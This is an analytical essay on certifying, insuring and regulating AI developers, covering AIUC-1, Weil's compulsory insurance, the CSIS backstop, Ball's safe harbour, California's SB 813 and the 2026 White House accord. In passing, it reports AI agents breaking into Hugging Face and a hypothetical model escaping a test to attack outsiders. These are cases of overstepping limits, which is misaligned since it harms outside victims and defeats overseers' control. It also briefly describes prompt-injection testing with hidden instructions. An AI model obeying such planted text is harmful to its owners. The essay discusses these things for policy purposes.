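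The record of cyber insurance mostly supports the sceptics. CSIS summarises a 2025 study by Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions about security, and did little to enforce their requirements. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance the criminals. Trout and colleagues, though much keener on insurance, agree that insurers kept their loss data to themselves and struggled to agree on minimum security measures.

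Insurers eventually began to expect multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Trout and colleagues think that requiring it earlier could have reduced the surge in ransomware that sharply raised premiums in 2020 and 2021. But while premiums were low and insurers were competing for customers, a strict insurer would have lost business to a lax one, a problem the first gatekeeper to impose a requirement usually faces.

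Boilers were easier to regulate through insurance than computer networks are. Boiler faults were visible, a repair could last for years, and one explosion did not set off others across the country. AI is more like computer networks than boilers in all three respects.

### Insurers and AI in 2025 and 2026

Most business insurance policies don't mention AI, so they may cover AI losses that the insurer never considered. Trout and colleagues estimate that this "silent cover" makes up more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents. Trout and two of the colleagues work for a company that sells AI insurance, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some in the industry regard such warnings as overblown and part of a sales campaign. A source with less commercial stake, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026),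 compared 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products, additions and exclusions, and also found a mixture of explicit cover, silent cover and active exclusion.

Insurers have started to exclude AI from ordinary policies. The data company Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording and is unrelated to the ISO in Geneva, produced three exclusions for generative AI that American insurers could use from January 2026. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurance groups have applied to state regulators to adopt AI exclusions, and by April the regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests. In July Verisk confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

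Some AI exclusions are very broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff could strip a defendant of its cover just by alleging that AI was involved. But insurers don't always use the exclusions they have had approved. AIG has said that it has no current plans to apply its own.

An exclusion gives nobody a reason to seek certification, because a careful company loses the same cover as a careless one. The certificate becomes valuable only when an insurer offers cover to those who hold it. A small market for AI policies has begun to do something like this:

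- Munich Re has sold a policy since 2018 that pays when an AI system's measured performance falls below an agreed level.
- Armilla, an agency backed by two syndicates at Lloyd's of London, sells up to $25m of cover for failures such as inaccurate answers.
- Beazley asks structured questions about how a company governs its AI before it will provide cover.
- The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which employs Trout, offers up to $50m and requires certification first.

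In May 2026, Abraham and Catherine Sharkey predicted that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because insurers were already paying some claims under existing policies and they expected a specialist market to grow. Their prediction is plausible for ordinary mistakes by a company's chatbot.

There is less reason for optimism about losses that hit many companies at once. Trout and colleagues report that three developers supply over 80 percent of the models that businesses use. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $10m loss. Its expected claims are $100m a year. If the losses are independent, $200m would be enough to pay them in all but one or two years in a thousand. If every company uses the same model and the losses all come from one fault in it, the expected claims are still $100m, but the insurer pays nothing in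 99 years out of 100 and owes $10bn in the other.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers can't afford one developer's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by failures of the underlying model. This is prudent, but it removes the best reason a customer's insurer would have to ask how carefully OpenAI or Anthropic built the model. Trout and colleagues also warn that the exclusion will be hard to apply without good technical records, because someone has to work out whether the fault lay in the model or in how the customer set it up.

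### AIUC-1, a certificate tied to insurance

AIUC launched its certificate, AIUC-1, in 2025. Rune Kvist, the company's chief executive, was an early employee of Anthropic, and his co-founder Rajiv Dattani was chief operating officer of the evaluator METR. Fortune (2025) also lists an Anthropic co-founder among the investors. AIUC takes on more of the work than any other organisation in the certification chains described so far:

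| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Writes and updates the standard | AIUC |
| Approves the auditors | AIUC |
| Helps applicants find and fix gaps | AIUC |
| Collects evidence and writes the audit report | An auditor the applicant chooses |
| Tests the agent | AIUC |
| Issues the certificate | AIUC |
| Sells insurance to certified companies | AIUC |

The auditors include Schellman, which also certified Anthropic's AI management system, and BSI, which audits the applicant's policies, processes and operational controls.

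An applicant first decides which agents to submit. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says that companies with several agents usually start with the riskiest, and that the whole process takes most of them four to eight weeks. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional approval as an auditor, says that auditors review the agent's code, settings and logs. The agent is then tested with thousands of hostile prompts, which Schellman says are scenarios drawn from real incidents. A tester might, for example, hide instructions in a document to see whether the agent follows them instead of its owner's. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, between annual audits.

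AIUC-1 is much more specific than ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't directly mention the problem of agents inventing facts, and it leaves each company to define its own measures for checking that its systems work. AIUC-1 prescribes safeguards, such as filters that check whether the source material supports an answer, and requires agents to reach set scores in tests. A buyer therefore learns something about how the agent behaves as well as how its owner manages it.

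The certificate has weak points too. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so each company decides what to submit for assessment, including which tools and data. Some requirements on safety and effects on society call for judgement, and documents alone can satisfy them. Applicants also choose their auditors, who compete for repeat business.

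ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, is the best-documented holder. It says it was the first voice AI company to obtain the certificate together with insurance. It is also a technical contributor to the standard, so it has helped write the rules for its own assessment. This isn't unusual for technical standards, since users often know the problems best, but it makes ElevenLabs a poor test of whether the certificate can make a reluctant company improve.

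The most serious criticism, which Zeltser cites from Zack Korman, is that AIUC has conflicts of interest at every step because it writes the standard, tests agents against it, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Each certificate AIUC grants creates a possible insurance customer, and AIUC helps applicants pass tests that it marks itself.

AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money on a bad agent they had certified. This is a good answer in principle, and the same incentive made Hartford's inspectors careful. Its strength in practice depends on how much of each loss AIUC would bear. Specialist agencies often sell policies backed by other insurers' capital, as Armilla does, and those insurers then bear most of the loss. AIUC also lacks this incentive when a company gets the certificate without buying the insurance,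 or when the policy doesn't cover the harm.

AIUC-1 certifies particular AI agents and does not accredit the companies that develop the models inside them. Trout and colleagues state that it contains no controls for those developers. A bank that bought a certified agent built on Claude could learn from the certification how that agent responds to attacks, but not how Anthropic protects its models from theft or what it does with unreleased ones. Anthropic or OpenAI could seek certification for its own agent, but the assessment would not cover the rest of the company.

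### What insurers could demand of a frontier developer

Frontier developers buy little insurance for their size. CSIS cites an October 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had up to $300m of cover for new AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn from its own funds to settle a copyright case. Insurers are unwilling to sell much more cover. Kalinich said in 2025 that the industry did not yet have enough capacity for the companies that supply AI models.

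A premium discount would therefore be worth very little. If a developer paid $15m a year for $300m of cover, a 20 percent discount for accreditation, about what anaesthetists received, would save it $3m a year. A thorough examination of the whole company could easily cost more, and neither sum would matter much to a company of OpenAI's size.

Refusing cover altogether would not have much effect either. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A captive is unlikely to demand accreditation that its owner doesn't want.

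Business customers could require developers to carry more insurance, as ports do with tankers, but at present the developers set the contract terms. OpenAI's standard contract limits what it owes a customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months. OpenAI, Anthropic and others make an exception for some copyright and similar claims, but not for wrongful death, discrimination or fraud. Large companies accept these limits because they have few other places to buy a leading model.

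Insurance for directors and officers might give an insurer more influence. It pays when shareholders sue the people who run a company, and few people will join a large listed company's board without it. Now that Anthropic is listed, an insurer could ask for an outside safety assessment before covering its board. No insurer is known to have done so. An insurer's main concern, like an underwriter's, would be misleading statements to shareholders, so an honest description of a danger may be enough to satisfy it.

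For the worst accidents, insurance provides even less of a reason to check the developer's work. An insurer's expected yearly cost from a catastrophe is roughly

p·λ·min(H, L)

where *p* is the yearly chance of the catastrophe, *λ* is the chance that a court holds the developer liable and the insurer has to pay, *H* is the harm, and *L* is the most the policy will pay. Suppose an AI-enabled disaster would cost the world $5tn and has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year. The expected harm is $5bn a year. If the developer has a 30 percent chance of being held liable and carries $300m of cover, the disaster adds only $90,000 a year to the insurer's expected costs. An accreditation that halved the danger would be worth $2.5bn a year to the public and $45,000 to the insurer.

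*λ* may be low even for smaller accidents, because the victims are often strangers to the developer. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the two companies had no contract that settled who should pay. Hugging Face asked for a full record of what the agents did and $100m worth of computing to help the AI community defend itself. CSIS reported that OpenAI had agreed to neither. The victim's own insurance may not help either, because existing policies may not cover such an attack, according to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*. If victims can't establish who is liable, the developer's insurer has no claim to pay and so has little reason to prevent such accidents.

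### Weil's case for required insurance

Weil would deal with part of this problem by requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. He objects to the leading alternative, in which developers choose and pay government-licensed private assessors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). An assessor that depends on a developer for repeat business has reason to be lenient, and he doubts that a government with too little expertise to regulate AI could police the assessors well. An insurer, by contrast, would have to pay for the harm if it underestimated the danger.

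The government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay, as it already does for other kinds of insurance. The insurers would assess the developers, and could hire the same experts as an IVO or pay an outside evaluator who would answer to them instead of to the developer. Weil's policy would cover the whole company for a year at a time, but some changes would trigger a new assessment sooner, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to let anyone download a model. This is closer to accreditation than AIUC-1 is, because the insurer would look at how the developer operates as a whole.

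Insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had much experience of losses, and Weil uses this to answer the objection that AI risk is too new to price. Trout and colleagues give some support for Weil's argument. In the 1970s nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran, which later experience showed was roughly right. A government report from the same period had put it at 1 in 20,000. But reactors were similar enough to compare and changed slowly, whereas an AI developer may release a very different model every few months.

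A higher minimum would make inspection worth more to the insurer. Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance a year of causing a $2bn accident and a 50 percent chance of being held liable for it. With today's $300m policy, the insurer expects to pay $3m a year. If the law required $10bn of cover, the insurer would expect to pay $20m a year and could justify spending several million on a thorough inspection. For the $5tn disaster in the earlier example, the same $10bn policy would raise the insurer's expected cost to only $3m.

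Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks, because an insurer can't pay more than it has. He would require insurers to publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He also suggests making every frontier developer pay part of the cost of a catastrophe that any of them causes, as reactor operators must, and letting courts award punitive damages for near misses. He expects the precautions that prevent ordinary accidents, such as stronger containment during testing, to reduce the chance of a catastrophe too. This seems right for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, but it is less clear for a danger that appears only in a much more capable model, since insurers would have no smaller accidents to learn from.

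Abraham and Schwarcz's doubts also apply to this plan. An insurer could charge a careless developer more without requiring it to change, and a developer as rich as Anthropic might just pay. Weil regards a high premium as a tax on danger and secrecy, which would at least make carelessness expensive. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so an insurer couldn't spread one enormous claim across many small premiums, and few insurers may want to take part.

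### The CSIS backstop

CSIS wants the federal government to stand behind private insurers when losses are too large for them. It prefers the layered system that Congress created for nuclear power in 1957. For the figures, it uses a sketch by Trout and colleagues:

1. Private cover would pay the first $500m or so.
2. An industry-funded pool would pay the next layer, up to the low tens of billions.
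3. The federal government would pay above that.

Developers and insurers would still have a reason to prevent accidents, because they would lose their own money first. CSIS prefers this to the federal terrorism insurance programme, which it says has encouraged carelessness by acting as a subsidy. The law would also have to define which model failures qualify, how large the losses must be, and who decides. Otherwise insurers and the government could spend years in court over a definition, as Merck and its insurers did over whether a 2017 cyberattack was an act of war.

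CSIS recommends that Congress prepare the backstop now but wait for better data on AI accidents before setting its terms. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, paid for the CSIS paper, which also recommends licensing IVOs. In response to Weil, CSIS argues that an insurer relying on an IVO's report would still have its own money at risk, so the two approaches could work together. This argument holds only if the developer buys substantial insurance, which frontier developers can currently avoid.

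Both proposals need legislation. Weil thinks amending a bill already before Congress would be enough for his. His law would require developers to buy insurance, and insurers would decide whether to demand accreditation. A developer could refuse accreditation without breaking the law, but it might then be unable to find the insurance it needed to operate legally. The backstop would not put this pressure on developers unless Congress made accreditation a condition of its protection. Without that condition, the backstop could weaken insurers' interest in inspecting developers, because taxpayers would bear the largest losses.

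## Law in the background: recognition, safe harbours and the limits on private compulsion

A law can make accreditation hard to refuse without requiring it, as Medicare's deemed status does through payment. Lawmakers can also publish a list of approved assessors, protect assessed companies from lawsuits, let courts treat a private standard as evidence of reasonable care, or threaten a stricter law if companies don't cooperate.

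### How law adds force without an order

An official list of assessors saves gatekeepers from having to judge the assessors themselves. A bank that wants its AI supplier assessed, for example, can write "an assessor on the state's list" into the contract. But a list has no force until a gatekeeper uses it. Colleges, for example, care about the Department of Education's list of recognised accreditors because student aid depends on it.

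A safe harbour gives companies that meet a stated standard some legal protection, usually from liability. Ohio created one for cybersecurity in 2018. If customers sue a company after a data breach, it can defend itself by showing that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as the ISO/IEC 27000 series. Ohio doesn't require an outside certificate, but a certificate is convenient proof.

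Legal protection varies in strength. A company that proves it qualifies for an affirmative defence defeats the claim, even if everything the victim says is true. A rebuttable presumption makes the court assume that the company was careful until the victim produces evidence that it wasn't. The weakest form only lets the jury take an assessment into account.

Courts sometimes give private standards legal weight without a statute. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a college football player had lost his leg below the knee after a hospital treated a fracture poorly. The Illinois Supreme Court let the jury consider the Joint Commission's accreditation standards in deciding whether the hospital had been careful. Following common practice is not a complete defence, though, because a whole industry can be careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), a federal appeals court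 held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, although many tugs lacked them.

The threat of regulation gives companies more reason to volunteer for private assessment together than alone. Suppose a proposed law would cost each of five developers $200m a year, and private assessment would cost each of them $10m a year. If each developer that volunteers lowers the chance of the law by 2 percentage points, one that volunteers alone saves an expected $4m, less than the assessment costs. If all five volunteer, the chance falls by 10 points and each saves an expected $20m. The threat therefore encourages rivals to act together, which can expose them to antitrust liability.

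### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a much larger role for private assessors in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Their scheme works like this:

1. The government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of a certain kind of accident.
2. It licenses several private regulators that it expects to achieve those results.
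3. It requires each AI company to hire one of them. The private regulator writes the detailed rules, checks that the company follows them and penalises it if it doesn't.
4. Companies compare the regulators' costs and efficiency, and can switch.
5. The government checks each regulator's results and can take away its licence.

This is a mandate because companies have to hire someone, though they may choose whom. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) draws heavily on the idea and quotes Hadfield and Clark's expectation that private regulators would invent new methods, some using AI.

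The main objection is that companies may prefer the least demanding regulator. The government can prevent this only if it can tell an efficient regulator from a lax one, which is feasible for frequent accidents but not for rare disasters. Suppose a strict regulator keeps the chance of a disaster among its clients at 0.1 percent a year, while a lax one lets it rise to 1 percent. After ten years, the lax regulator would still have about a 90 percent chance of a clean record. The government would therefore have to judge the regulators' methods as well as their results, which requires much of the expertise it hoped to get from them.

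### Ball's exchange of certification for legal protection

Dean Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, the non-profit that promotes IVOs, wanted developers to volunteer. His proposal has seven steps:

1. A legislature creates a government commission that licenses private standard-setting bodies. They must be technically credible and independent of the industry.
2. A developer may ask one of these bodies to certify that it meets the body's safety and security standards. The body audits the developer once a year.
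3. A certified developer can't be sued in tort (the law of wrongful injury) for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
4. The commission periodically audits and relicenses the private bodies.
5. A developer loses the protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
6. A private body can withdraw the protection from a developer that breaks its standards.
7. The commission can revoke the licence of a private body that is negligent itself, for example by ignoring a developer's violations.

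This comes close to accreditation, because Ball wants the private bodies to examine the whole company, including its internal models, research practices and security. He thinks rules for individual models would soon be out of date, since developers now change their models almost weekly.

He defends the legal protection by comparing AI with the telephone network and electricity. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, he argues, and it would be absurd to make an electricity company pay for every crime committed with a computer. Without the protection, he says, judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first standards, case by case. He also notes that only about half the money from tort cases reaches victims.

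The comparison is weaker than it looks because a phone company has little control over what callers say, while a developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and can monitor how people use it. As Ball acknowledges, governments also regulate many of these older industries heavily, so those industries did not get their protection in exchange for a private certificate alone. Under Ball's plan, a victim of misuse might recover nothing if the culprit had no money. Weil's plan for compulsory insurance would do more for that victim because it leaves the developer liable and ensures that someone can pay.

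Ball expects the main danger to be that developers will seek out the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, he proposes that if the commission revokes a certifier's licence, all its clients lose their protection, including those that did nothing wrong. A careful developer therefore has reason to avoid a certifier known for accepting careless developers.

This penalty is probably too severe to be credible. If one certifier served three of the five leading developers, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits because of one company's failure. Medicare officials would find it hard to withdraw recognition from the Joint Commission for a similar reason. The developers would also share an interest in persuading the licensing commission to overlook the failure.

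The protection a developer gains also doesn't match what the certifier examines. Ball's protection doesn't cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, and his example is a model that escapes from a test and attacks outsiders. A very similar attack hit Hugging Face in July 2026, and certification would not have protected OpenAI from a lawsuit over it. This limit is fair to victims, but it gives a developer worried mainly about such incidents little reason to volunteer. Ball suggests some variations, such as replacing full protection with a presumption of reasonable care when property damage exceeds $500m.

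### How California's SB 813 lost its main incentive

An early version of California's SB 813 offered developers a similar bargain. The bill began in February 2025 as a proposal about occupational therapists' records, according to the versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The following month its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with a plan for private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, that would certify AI models and applications. Later versions renamed them IVOs.

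| Version | Who approves the assessors | What an assessment does in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Gives a full defence against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney General | Makes the court presume that the developer took reasonable care, until evidence shows otherwise |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | No stated effect |
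| July 2026 | A state agency, using the commission's criteria | Counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case |
| Law of September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case |

This weakened the incentive to seek certification. Suppose a developer expects to pay $100m a year in claims over its models, and certification would cost it $20m. The defence of March 2025 could save it nearly all of the $100m. If the presumption of May 2025 defeated two-fifths of the claims by value, it would save the developer $40m, still more than certification costs. If an audit that counts only as relevant evidence saved it $4m, certification would not be worth buying for the legal benefit alone.

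Under the January 2026 version of the bill, IVOs would have certified models and applications, ordered corrections and withdrawn approval from those that fell short. The final law has no certification scheme, so IVOs have no approval to withdraw. It also drops the commission and its planned two tiers of state standards, one for minimum compliance and one for advanced safety. An Assembly committee had estimated that the version with the commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars.

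The bill became law, although some commentary from the summer of 2026 says that it failed. It stalled in a Senate committee in May 2025, but the Senate passed a revised version in January 2026, and both houses approved the final text on August 30. Governor Newsom signed it on September 9, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the law as a voluntary framework.

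California's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to decide how assessors can apply to become IVOs, what qualifies them and how they can lose the designation. Applicants must describe the tests and methods they intend to use. The agency must consider whether applicants have technical staff and can reach conclusions free of the assessed company's control. IVOs may charge the companies they assess market-rate fees, but the fee can't depend on the result. They must also report their methods and any relevant funding changes to the state every year.

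A companion bill, AB 1405, concerns a state register of AI auditors. A register mainly identifies who is in the business and lets the state remove the worst auditors from the list. SB 813 uses "AI auditor" for anyone who checks a company's internal controls for compliance with state law, and reserves "IVO" for auditors who have shown the state that they can assess the risks of a model or system. The July version of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 became law, but the final text dropped that condition.

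SB 813 states explicitly that no developer has to hire an IVO and that California does not endorse any AI system. In a statement that CalMatters reproduces, Anthropic supported the bill as a way to build up a supply of evaluators who can "check the homework" of developers. Supporting the bill put little burden on Anthropic, since the company can still decline to hire an IVO.

The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, opposed the bill to the end. It feared that giving audits a role in lawsuits could make them a "de facto expectation", which would be a form of compulsion. Its fear has some basis. Under the law, failing to meet a standard isn't enough on its own to make a developer liable, and the clause on evidence mentions only audits that a company has had. But a victim's lawyer could still ask a jury why a developer had skipped an assessment that its competitors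 bought. That question becomes more damaging as more developers hire IVOs.

The list of designated IVOs may be more useful than the clause on evidence. An insurer or a large customer that wanted an AI developer assessed could ask for a California-designated IVO. SB 813 makes that requirement easier to specify, but it gives no gatekeeper a new reason to impose it.

### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes its four layers of oversight. Each company agrees to:

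1. monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking
2. appoint an internal team to make sure that the monitoring works
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it
4. give an independent committee of its board responsibility for the whole arrangement.

The accord has no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own. It also has no recognition body to decide whether an auditor is competent.

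The auditor's task is narrow too. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". A company's controls could be weak and still operate as it intended. An accreditor would compare the company with a standard that the company didn't write, but the signatories have so far promised only to meet and establish one.

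Officials met the companies on December 3 and agreed on dates, which CNA (2026) reported:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place.
- By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same January date, it "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

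The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards. This could help if the auditors influence those standards, but an auditor that accepts the work in December won't know exactly what it has to check. The White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline.

A company that broke its promise could still face legal action. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often done so when a company broke its published privacy policy. It might treat a false claim to have hired an independent auditor similarly. Shareholders could sue a listed company such as Anthropic over a similar claim. But these laws punish dishonesty, and a company that openly withdrew from the accord would probably not break them.

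The threat of a stricter law gives the accord most of its force. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A new federal task force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of October 4, or around February 1, 2027, a day after the last of the accord's deadlines. A company that missed those deadlines would give the task force an argument for compulsion. But Trump has called the arrangement "self-policing" and rejected heavier regulation, so the companies may reasonably doubt that he would carry out the threat.

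### A body like FINRA

The industry-funded standards body that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in July 2026 would be more demanding. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the SEC, the federal securities regulator. Independent technical experts would hold most of the proposed body's board seats. According to TechCentral, the dangers it would test for are cyberattacks, biological threats and deceptive behaviour.

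Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. They would also face pressure to publish technical details, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*, once the tests had proved effective, frontier models "would be required to pass" before companies could offer them in the United States. A developer that expected this mandate would have good reason to join the voluntary stage early and influence the tests.

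FINRA's history is a better guide to the voluntary stage than its present form. A 1938 law let securities dealers form a private association under the SEC's supervision, and they founded FINRA's predecessor the following year. Joining was voluntary, but the law let the association forbid members from giving outsiders better prices than the general public got. A dealer who stayed out lost the trade discounts that much of the business depended on, so most dealers had to join. In 1983, Congress made membership mandatory for nearly all firms that deal with the public.

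This is a rare case of competitors legally compelling one another to join a private regulator, and it worked because Congress had authorised the discrimination. AI developers don't trade with each other in the same way, so the body Hassabis proposes would need something else to withhold. It could withhold information about attacks on models, but it would be perverse to keep safety information from the developers who most needed it.

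Amodei agreed with the direction of Hassabis's plan but preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, like the one that certifies aircraft. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted his proposed body running before the end of 2026. The September accord did not create it, and the White House's statement after the December meeting did not mention such a body. For now, the six signatories have separate auditors, and no single body compares them all.

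### Where a mandate begins

A useful test of whether a scheme is voluntary is what happens to a developer that refuses assessment but does nothing else wrong. Under SB 813 and the accord, no law punishes it. Illinois's SB 315 and the federal FRONTIER Act are mandates, because they make safety duties a matter of law. Hassabis's plan would become one at its second stage. Because the state supplies the penalty, a mandate doesn't need a gatekeeper and can reach a developer with no customers or insurance. It may still use private assessors, including those that another state has designated under a voluntary scheme.

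### Antitrust limits on exclusion

A private body that can exclude companies from a market can abuse that power. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a safety standard can be such an agreement if it shuts out a rival without good reason.

In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to Harold Silver, a Dallas securities dealer who was not a member. It gave him no warning and refused to tell him why. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that this violated the Sherman Act. The exchange's legal duty to police its members might have justified cutting Silver off, but only if it had told him the reasons and let him answer them.

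The Court later made clear that the lack of a hearing doesn't automatically make an exclusion illegal. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a purchasing cooperative had expelled a shop without a hearing. The Court said judges should weigh the actual effect on competition unless the group had market power or controlled something its rivals needed to compete. An accreditor with compulsory force would often control something of that kind.

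*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) involved the society whose boiler code grew partly out of insurers' inspections. Hydrolevel sold a device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of its main competitor helped to run the society's committee on such devices. He and his colleagues arranged for an inquiry to be sent to the society. The society's reply implied that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe, and the competitor's salesmen showed it to customers. The committee's chairman, who helped with the scheme, worked for Hartford Steam Boiler.

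The Supreme Court held the society itself liable, although it had gained nothing and its leaders had not approved the scheme. The Court reasoned that customers trusted the answer because it came in the society's name, and that liability would encourage such bodies to supervise their volunteers. An AI standards body would risk the same liability if it let a developer's employee interpret a rule that affected a competitor's model.

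In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of the National Fire Protection Association's electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its 1980 meeting, and the plastic proposal lost by 394 to 390. The steel makers argued that they were effectively lobbying, which antitrust law protects, because states usually turn the code into law. The Supreme Court disagreed because the association was a private body whose voters included people with a financial interest in the result. An AI developer can therefore lobby Congress for a rule that hurts its rivals, but it doesn't have the same protection if it packs a private committee with its supporters.

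Accreditors have had similar trouble, since a rule that appears to guarantee quality can mainly benefit the people who wrote it. In 1995 the Justice Department accused the American Bar Association of letting law professors use accreditation to raise their own salaries. The association settled the case and agreed to stop collecting salary data for accreditation.

State approval doesn't necessarily protect such a body from antitrust law. Dentists on North Carolina's licensing board tried to stop non-dentists from selling teeth whitening, and in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that a state board run by practising competitors is exempt from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. SB 813 avoids most of this problem by leaving designation to a government agency. Hassabis's proposed majority of independent experts would reduce the danger, but the danger would also depend on how those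 experts were chosen and who could overrule them.

### A right to reasons and a hearing

Some courts also require private bodies to treat people fairly, even if they haven't harmed competition. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, an orthodontist named Leon Pinsker sued a professional society that had refused to admit him. The state's supreme court held in 1974 that a private group that controls important economic opportunities must tell an applicant why it rejected him and give him a fair chance to respond. In 2000 the court extended the fairness requirement to a powerful insurer that had dropped a doctor from its approved list.

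These cases mostly protect people's ability to practise their profession, so a court might not extend them to a company worth over a trillion dollars. But their reasoning fits, because it depends on the private body's power. It would probably not cover an accreditation that a developer could easily refuse.

Courts largely defer to accreditors on matters of judgement. A massage school in Missouri lost its accreditation and persuaded a trial judge to restore it and award damages. In 2015 a federal appeals court reversed the decision, because the accreditor had followed a fair process and had evidence for its conclusion. A careful AI accreditor would face little risk from such a lawsuit. But a fair process, with its notices, replies and appeals, takes months, and a developer might release a new model before it ended.

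### When a private body uses the government's power

The US Constitution limits how far the government can hand its powers to private organisations. Usually, a private organisation may help a government agency if the agency stays in charge. Purely voluntary accreditation doesn't raise a constitutional problem, but a law that requires membership or gives the accreditor's decisions legal effect raises a serious one. Consumer groups made this constitutional objection to Medicare's reliance on the Joint Commission around 1970.

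In the most relevant case, FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, through a fast procedure that could have put the company out of business before the SEC reviewed the decision. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that this was probably unconstitutional and barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had had a chance to review the decision. The court did not strike down FINRA as a whole. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025.

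The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body that Congress empowered in 2020, has produced more disagreement. It writes and enforces rules on doping and racetrack safety, under the FTC's supervision:

- In 2022 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi (the Fifth Circuit) struck down the arrangement because the FTC couldn't change the authority's rules. Congress then gave the FTC that power.
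- In 2023 the Sixth Circuit, a court of equal rank, upheld the amended law.
- In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted the authority's rulemaking but not its enforcement, which it thought the FTC controlled too little. The Eighth Circuit sided with the authority two months later.
- In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the Fifth and Eighth Circuits' decisions and told both courts to reconsider.

The Supreme Court had just upheld a federal telephone subsidy that relies on a private company's calculations, because the Federal Communications Commission keeps the final say. That ruling helps private bodies that advise or calculate, but how much it helps one that investigates and punishes is less clear. The horseracing order therefore reopened the question without settling it.

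A FINRA-style body for AI would face this problem at Hassabis's second stage. If a developer needed its approval to sell a model in the United States, a federal agency would have to be able to change the body's rules and review a refusal, perhaps before the refusal took effect. Ball's plan might have a milder version of the problem, because a private certifier would decide which companies victims could sue. SB 813 is legally safer because an IVO's opinion binds nobody.

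### Rivals who write a standard together

The accord invites competitors to agree on safety standards, and Amodei has gone further by asking for an industry-wide slowdown. The two carry different legal risks. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat an agreement to develop AI more slowly as a restriction on output or innovation, the kind of harm antitrust law exists to prevent. An agreement on how to test a model is easier to defend because each company can still decide what to build and when to release it.

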